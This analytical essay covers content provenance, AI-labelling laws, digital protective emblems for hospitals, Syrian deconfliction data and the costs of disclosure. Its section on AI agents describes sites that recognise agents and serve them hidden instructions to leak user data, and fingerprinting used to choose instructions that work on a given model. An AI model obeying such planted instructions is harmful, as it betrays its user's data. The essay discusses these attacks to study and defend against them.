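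Social networks matter more to the reader in the example, and the test results so far are discouraging. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and they had to open the video's description to see this. The publication Indicator ran a larger test that year and found that platforms had labelled only about 30% of roughly 500 AI-generated posts. Both tests are more than a year old, and TikTok has since joined C2PA's steering committee.

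The platforms' latest changes mostly concern labels, not signed records. In November 2026, X was testing automatic detection of AI posts (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). On 2 December, Instagram made creators more responsible for labelling (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), while Facebook changed its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). These measures may well reduce the number of unlabelled AI pictures, but they don't help a photographer prove that a picture is real, and a false detection could keep people from seeing it.

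### Legal duties to mark generated content

The EU, California and China all require some marking of AI-generated content, but they place the duties on different parties.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
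| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers of such systems | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| The same Act, as amended in 2025 | Large online platforms | Show users provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
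| The same Act, as amended in 2025 | Makers of cameras and phones | Let users embed provenance data | 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels, and check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus gave existing generators the four extra months but didn't delay the duty to disclose deepfakes. Both European duties have exceptions. Article 50(2) doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing, and Article 50(4) exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor checks it and the paper takes responsibility for it.

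The European Commission published a code of practice on both duties on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Independent experts wrote the code, which companies can choose to follow to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's AI Office will review it at least every two years, which seems slow given how quickly researchers break watermarks.

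OpenAI introduced its text watermark in response to the AI Act. In October, it announced plans to start marking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere. Goedecke expects that developers will eventually have to offer everyone in the EU a free way to check for watermarks, but OpenAI's detector is still restricted.

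California's rule for platforms addresses the step where the photograph is most likely to lose its record of origin. From January 2027, a large social network that knowingly strips the newspaper's record will risk a penalty, at least where the record follows a widely adopted standard and keeping it is technically feasible. The EU's Article 50 places no comparable duty on platforms that only host a picture.

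China's rules are the strictest in requiring platforms to look for marks. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden label in the file, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform detects signs of AI. The rules also ban maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a log for at least six months.

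### A valid record of a false scene

None of these laws or signatures can show that a scene was real. If someone pays actors to lie among rubble, a camera that works properly will still give the picture a valid signature. It will do the same for a photograph of a high-quality screen, even if it has no flaw like Nikon's. Even a genuine photograph of the Boronian hospital doesn't show who bombed it, or whether soldiers had been firing from the roof. The newspaper would still need witnesses, other pictures and perhaps satellite images.

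C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Yet in its explainer it suggests marking verified content with a badge to show that the content and its provenance are "authentic and intact". C2PA uses "authentic" to mean that nobody has tampered with the file, but many viewers will take it to mean that the picture shows what happened. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that some promotional material has encouraged this confusion. A label such as "Taken with a Nikon camera, cropped, published by this newspaper" would show readers what the validator had checked, though it would take up more room than a badge.

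## When a mark makes its bearer a target

Whether a mark helps its bearer depends on who sees it and how they react. If a newspaper publishes a photograph of a bombed hospital with a provenance record, readers can check where and when the photographer took it. The army that bombed the hospital can check too, and may want to find the photographer. Protective emblems, signed agent names and "I am an AI" notices have the same drawback, because people who mean harm can read them as easily as anyone else.

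### Three kinds of attacker

Suppose 100 attackers come across a hospital's server. Of these, 40 respect valid marks, 50 ignore them, and 10 seek out marked targets because they want to hit hospitals. If the server is unmarked, each attacks it with probability 0.05, so the hospital can expect five attacks. If it is marked, the respectful 40 leave it alone, the indifferent 50 still account for 2.5 expected attacks, and the total depends on how often the hostile 10 attack.

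| Chance that each hostile attacker strikes the marked server | Attacks by the indifferent 50 | Attacks by the hostile ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Marking therefore helps as long as the hostile attackers' probability stays below 0.25, five times the ordinary rate. More generally, let *r* attackers respect marks and *h* seek them out, and let the mark raise the hostile attackers' probability from *p* to *q*. Marking reduces the number of attacks if *q*/*p* is less than 1 + *r*/*h*. The number of indifferent attackers doesn't affect this limit, so a hospital can't conclude that an emblem is useless just because most attackers would ignore it. But if ten attackers were respectful and 40 hostile, the limit would fall to 1.25 times the ordinary rate.

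The example probably overstates the mark's benefit, because someone who respects hospitals would attack an unmarked one mainly by mistake. If the respectful 40 attack an unmarked server with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, the hospital can expect only 3.4 attacks without a mark, and the break-even point falls from 0.25 to 0.09. But a mark might also deter some of the indifferent. With the original numbers, if it made ten of the 50 indifferent respectful, the break-even point would rise to 0.30.

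Nobody has measured these quantities for a digital emblem: the size of each group, how often each attacks unmarked hospitals, how much a mark attracts hostile attackers, or how many others it deters. The model also weights all attacks equally, though someone who wants to destroy a hospital will probably do more damage than malware that reaches it by accident.

### The ICRC's case for visibility

The ICRC expects respect to outweigh hostility. Laurent Gisel told Swissinfo that when states adopted the emblem in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, "but the opposite proved true". He added that "time will tell" whether this holds online. The precedent is encouraging, but a criminal on another continent lacks the reason an army had in 1864 to spare the enemy's ambulances, which was to protect its own.

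The experts the ICRC consulted for its 2022 report worried most that emblems would expose their bearers to attack. According to Rodenhäuser and colleagues, attackers could compile lists of marked "soft targets" or write malware that harms every system with an emblem. Sophisticated attackers can already find hospitals online, so an emblem would help them little, but it might lead less skilled attackers to targets they would otherwise have missed. An army that is already bombing hospitals or persecuting medical staff could also use emblems on medical devices or data to track the hospitals and staff.

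Not all criminals are hostile to hospitals. In 2020 the news site BleepingComputer asked several ransomware gangs whether they would spare health organisations during the pandemic. Some, including CLOP and DoppelPaymer, said they had never attacked facilities such as hospitals and would not start. Such promises are easy to make, but a gang that meant one could program its malware to avoid marked systems.

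Matthew Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn who presented one of the designs, expects that rogue states and commercial hackers will sometimes ignore the emblem. In The Record's *Could a ‘digital Red Cross emblem’ protect hospitals from cyber warfare?*, he argues that the emblem's success will depend on whether states punish attacks on marked systems more vigorously than ordinary cyberattacks. Such punishment would lead indifferent attackers to respect the emblem and might also restrain hostile ones.

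### Syrian hospitals that shared their coordinates

The Syrian civil war is the closest thing to a test of what happens when hospitals identify themselves to a hostile army. In 2014 OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, set up a "deconfliction" system through which aid organisations could report the coordinates of hospitals and other sites. OCHA passed the coordinates to the US-led coalition and later to Russia and Turkey, and expected Russia to inform its ally, the Syrian government. In March 2018 the Syrian American Medical Society (SAMS) and 11 other organisations shared the coordinates of 60 health facilities, which SAMS described as a last resort after seven years of attacks on healthcare.

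A Syrian government offensive in the north-west began in late April 2019, and bombs soon hit sites on the list. The UN set up a board of inquiry into seven incidents. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reprints the board's findings on four of them.

| Site | Who received its coordinates from OCHA | Attack in 2019 | Who the board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | Russia | 3 May | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
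| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia | Probably 1 and 7 May | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Ariha child protection centre | Russia | 28 July | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |
| Nayrab refugee camp | US-led coalition and Turkey | 14 May | Armed opposition or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |

OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for the first three sites. The board found no evidence that terrorists had taken over the Rakaya centre, which was treating patients at the time, although the Syrian government had claimed that they had taken over every health facility in Idlib. Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that the warring parties had failed in their legal duty to avoid attacks on listed facilities (UN News, 2020). The board did not directly blame Russia (The Moscow Times, *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia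 for Syria Hospital Attacks*, 2020).

These findings show that sharing coordinates did not protect the sites, but they do not show that it caused the attacks. Testing that would require comparing listed hospitals with similar unlisted ones, and the available figures allow only a rough comparison. A 2019 report from The Century Foundation, a US think tank, cites a count by the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) of 24 clinics attacked in the offensive's first month, six of which had shared their coordinates. SNHR (2019) estimates that between 20% and 50% of all medical facilities had shared theirs. If the share was 20%, attackers hit listed facilities about 1.3 times as often as unlisted ones; if it was 50%, they hit listed facilities only a third as often.

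Mohamad Katoub of SAMS counted nine listed clinics among about 22 that were hit. His figures put the ratio between 0.7 and 2.8, which is consistent with a large increase in risk, no effect or even some protection. Organisations also tended to list hospitals that aircraft or informants could easily find anyway, which would make listing look more dangerous than it was. SNHR couldn't say with certainty that sharing had led to the bombing, though it saw no benefit in continuing.

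Asharq Al-Awsat's *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria* describes a larger count by The New York Times, which found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of 182 listed sites since April. All 27 were hospitals or clinics. Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, told the Security Council that many listed sites that weren't hospitals had escaped attack. Attackers may have used the list to find the hospitals, but the pattern would be the same if they had found them by other means.

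Evidence about painted emblems is also inconclusive. *Determining the scope of attacks on health in four governorates of Syria* (Haar, Risko and colleagues, 2018) found that only 13 of 90 attacked facilities had a red cross, red crescent or other medical emblem. The marked facilities were not significantly more or less likely to suffer repeated attacks or to close. But the study covered only attacked facilities, so it can't show whether an emblem made a first attack more likely. Major hospitals averaged 3.3 attacks each, against 1.5 for other facilities, perhaps because they are easy to recognise from the air with or without an emblem.

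A UN commission reported in 2018 that health administrators in areas outside government control had stopped displaying emblems out of fear. According to Quartz, some hospitals also stopped reporting their coordinates and moved underground.

In Yemen, where OCHA ran a similar system, aid organisations had listed 64,000 sites by late 2018, compared with 778 in Syria. Lowcock called the Yemeni system "largely effective" at preventing accidental harm, which is the kind a mark can most easily prevent. In Syria, Physicians for Human Rights traced 509 of 566 attacks on medical facilities to the government or its allies. A hospital in Idlib therefore had to judge the intentions of one alliance, and an average across many independent attackers with different motives would have been little use.

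### AI agents that give their names

AI agents face refusal more often than attack. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular websites in October 2026 with software that changed only its User-Agent name, identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser or as one of several AI agents and other programs. They fetched each page several times as Chrome to measure how much it varied on its own.

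When the software identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused it and 5% served it an altered page. Only 0.5% refused it when it identified itself as the Firefox browser, and 5.7% when it identified itself as an unknown research bot. Sites also refused software posing as Googlebot about as often as software posing as an AI agent, so well-known automated names in general receive much of this treatment.

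The penalty seems to fall mainly on names that a site can't verify. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real web fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, to retrieve 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14%, for example because of a site's instructions to crawlers. Sites blocked only 2%. Web Bot Auth signatures could give agents without published addresses a similar way to prove their names. Until websites accept these signatures, an honest small developer has a reason to lie, because 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same software called itself Chrome.

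Some sites charge agents instead of turning them away. About 4% of refusals carried a code meaning that payment is required. This fee is for reading the page, and doesn't mean that shops charge agents more for goods.

Sites refuse agents much more often than they serve them special content. Chen and colleagues found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a news publisher, sent agents a page with a bank's sponsored copy, while people and Googlebot got the normal page. Chen and colleagues connect this with public reports about Time magazine. If an agent summarises such a page, its user can't easily tell that the advertisement was written for the agent alone.

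A malicious site could go further by recognising AI agents and showing them a hostile version of a page, as Zychlinski (2025) describes in *A Whole New World*. That version could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to reveal its user's data, while a person or security scanner that checked the same address would find a harmless page. The four cases above suggest that such attacks are uncommon on popular sites, but they are weak evidence about sites that criminals build for the purpose.

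Chen and colleagues recommend that services also fetch pages as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would expose both the sponsored page and many hostile ones. But an agent that openly identifies itself would then have to disguise itself for a second visit, and Amazon accuses Perplexity of that kind of disguise.

An agent that gives no name may still be recognised. Xu and Li's small test, described earlier, could separate agents from people and scripts by their behaviour. Other researchers are trying to identify particular agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of requests, details of the network connection and behaviour in the browser, while *Known By Their Actions* (2026) examines whether an agent's actions alone reveal which model controls it. An attacker who knew the model could choose instructions known to work on it. As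 such methods improve, an agent adds less to its risk by identifying itself honestly.

### The disclosure penalty for chatbots

A chatbot that discloses that it is AI mainly risks losing trust or sales. The best-known evidence is a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it didn't disclose that it was a bot, but disclosure at the start of the call cut its purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew it was a bot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

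That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the bot followed a tightly structured script and people have since had years of practice with much better systems. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers with experience of AI, which suggests that the penalty may shrink. They also found a smaller penalty when the disclosure came late in the conversation, but Article 50(5) of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure no later than the first interaction.

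Newer experiments still find that people respond less favourably when AI use is disclosed. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but telling them a reply came from AI reduced the effect. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that participants consistently trusted people and organisations less if they disclosed using AI for tasks such as writing and analysis than if they disclosed nothing. The second study concerns people who use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

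Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI, so a company that hides it risks losing more trust than it would by disclosing it. If disclosure lowers trust by ten points and exposure lowers it by 25, hiding preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is below 40%.

A customer who hangs up on a chatbot has done nothing wrong, unlike someone who bombs a hospital. The company loses a sale, but the customer may benefit from knowing they were talking to a chatbot. A disclosure law also spreads the cost more fairly, because an honest company no longer loses customers to a rival that doesn't disclose its chatbot.

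### Journalists and dissidents

The location may be the most dangerous part of a provenance record for a journalist in hiding. In December 2012 the magazine Vice published a photograph of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur who was hiding from the Belizean police. GPS coordinates in the file showed that he was in Guatemala. McAfee first claimed to have faked them, then admitted that they were right. His first story would have been much harder to believe if the camera had signed the coordinates, because a signature that helps a photographer rebut accusations of fakery also makes it harder to deny having been there.

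A camera's certificate can expose someone even if the picture's record doesn't include a location. Suppose the Boronian photographer publishes a wedding picture under their own name and the hospital picture anonymously. If both records carry the same camera certificate, the police can link the hospital picture to the photographer. Google avoids this on its Pixel 10 phones by signing each picture with a key that the phone never uses again. However, each phone then needs a constant supply of new certificates, and an investigator who discovers one forged picture can't use its certificate to find others from the same phone.

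The newspaper can instead redact the record. C2PA lets a later signer remove certain statements, such as the location, from an earlier record and declare the removal. The camera's signature stays valid because it covers a hash of each statement rather than the statement itself. But someone who knows the rest of the statement can guess locations and check each one against the hash. A city ten kilometres across contains only a million squares of ten metres by ten, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. C2PA therefore allows software to mix in random data before calculating the hash. After redaction, readers have to trust the newspaper about where the picture was taken, and a skyline or street sign in it may still reveal the place.

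Verifying identity creates a different danger, because someone has to store the names. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Commenters could still use pseudonyms in public, but the websites and their contractors held data that could identify them. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the Nate and Cyworld sites, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck down the rule.

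A personhood credential would hide a dissident's name from a forum, but the dissident would still post there under a lasting pseudonym. If they once mentioned a workplace or a sister's wedding, the police could use that detail to link their name to everything posted under the pseudonym.

Few of the people hunting a dissident will respect the mark, so the model loses its main benefit. The dissident must decide whether being believed is worth the risk of being found. That decision is personal, which is a good reason for tools to leave out names and locations unless the user adds them.

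### What each defence costs

Designers can limit exposure in several ways, each of which gives up something that makes marks useful.

| Defence | Whom or what it helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removable marks | Attackers who arrive after the removal | Respectful attackers no longer see the mark |
| Answers to only some queries | Attackers who get no answer | Honest verifiers may get none either, and later proof is weaker |
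| Short-lived marks | People who reuse old or stolen marks | Constant renewal, which may fail during a power cut or siege |
| Pseudonyms | People who try to link a mark to a name | Less accountability, and one slip can expose a whole history |
| Redaction | People who look for a particular detail | Readers must trust whoever removed it |
| Near-universal marking | Attackers who single out marked targets | The first to adopt the mark carry the most risk |

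Removing the emblem makes sense for a hospital that sees the mix of likely attackers change, for instance when a hostile army approaches. But Rodenhäuser and colleagues warn that others may already have recorded the emblem, which would break Fainchtein and colleagues' rule that removal must leave no evidence. An expired emblem also leaves evidence, so a short lifetime is no substitute for removal.

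This rule would be hard to follow with ADEM, because a hospital's commitment to its root key stays in the certificate logs after the emblem is gone. Verifiers must be able to recognise these entries, so attackers can probably search for them and compile the list of soft targets that the ICRC's experts feared.

Wide adoption of a mark helps most when attackers have limited time. If attackers can manage 20 strikes a year, each marked hospital can expect two if only ten are marked, but 0.02 if 1,000 are. Malware that harms every marked system at once has no such limit, so wide marking would give it more victims. Wide adoption protects AI agents commercially, because a shop that can easily turn away named agents when they bring 1% of its sales can't easily do so when they bring half.

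If nearly every photograph carried a provenance record, having one would likewise not draw attention to a journalist. But a GPS position inside the record would be no safer.

### When only some people get an answer

In the IETF draft, a server using assured response must answer every query about its emblem, while one using selective response may answer only some. A hospital might like to answer foreign armies and ignore criminals, but it would have to recognise who was asking. Army units that obey the law need to check for the emblem unnoticed, so they will try to look like anyone else, and the hospital could end up refusing the queries it most wants to answer.

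Selective response also makes false denials harder to expose. Suppose the Banksian unit attacks a marked hospital server and claims it looked for an emblem and found none. Under assured response, a neutral observer who fetched the emblem in the same hour can show that Banksia could almost certainly have fetched it too. The observer's copy proves much less under selective response, because the server may have answered the observer and ignored Banksia, in which case Banksia's claim would be true.

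The hospital could also lie by ignoring Banksia and later insisting that it had answered. A saved emblem with a valid signature proves that someone issued it, but Banksia has nothing to save if the hospital doesn't reply. If the server uses DNSSEC, it can send a signed reply that no emblem exists. A hospital that sent this reply to hide from Banksia would give its attacker a signed record to use as an excuse for the attack.

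OCHA's list in Syria worked much like selective response, and the board of inquiry had the same problem. OCHA had sent the Rakaya health centre's coordinates only to Russia. The board thought the Syrian government had very probably bombed the centre, but it couldn't establish whether the coordinates had reached that government. For the Nayrab refugee camp, it found no sign that anyone had informed the armed groups it suspected of the attack.

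The board recommended that OCHA notify all parties directly, including the Syrian government, unless an organisation formally objected for security reasons. It also wanted OCHA to ask every party to acknowledge receipt, which would make it much harder for an attacker to claim ignorance. A government can acknowledge a list of hospitals without revealing its plans, but a cyber unit that signed a receipt for one server's emblem would warn the server's owner that an attack might be coming.
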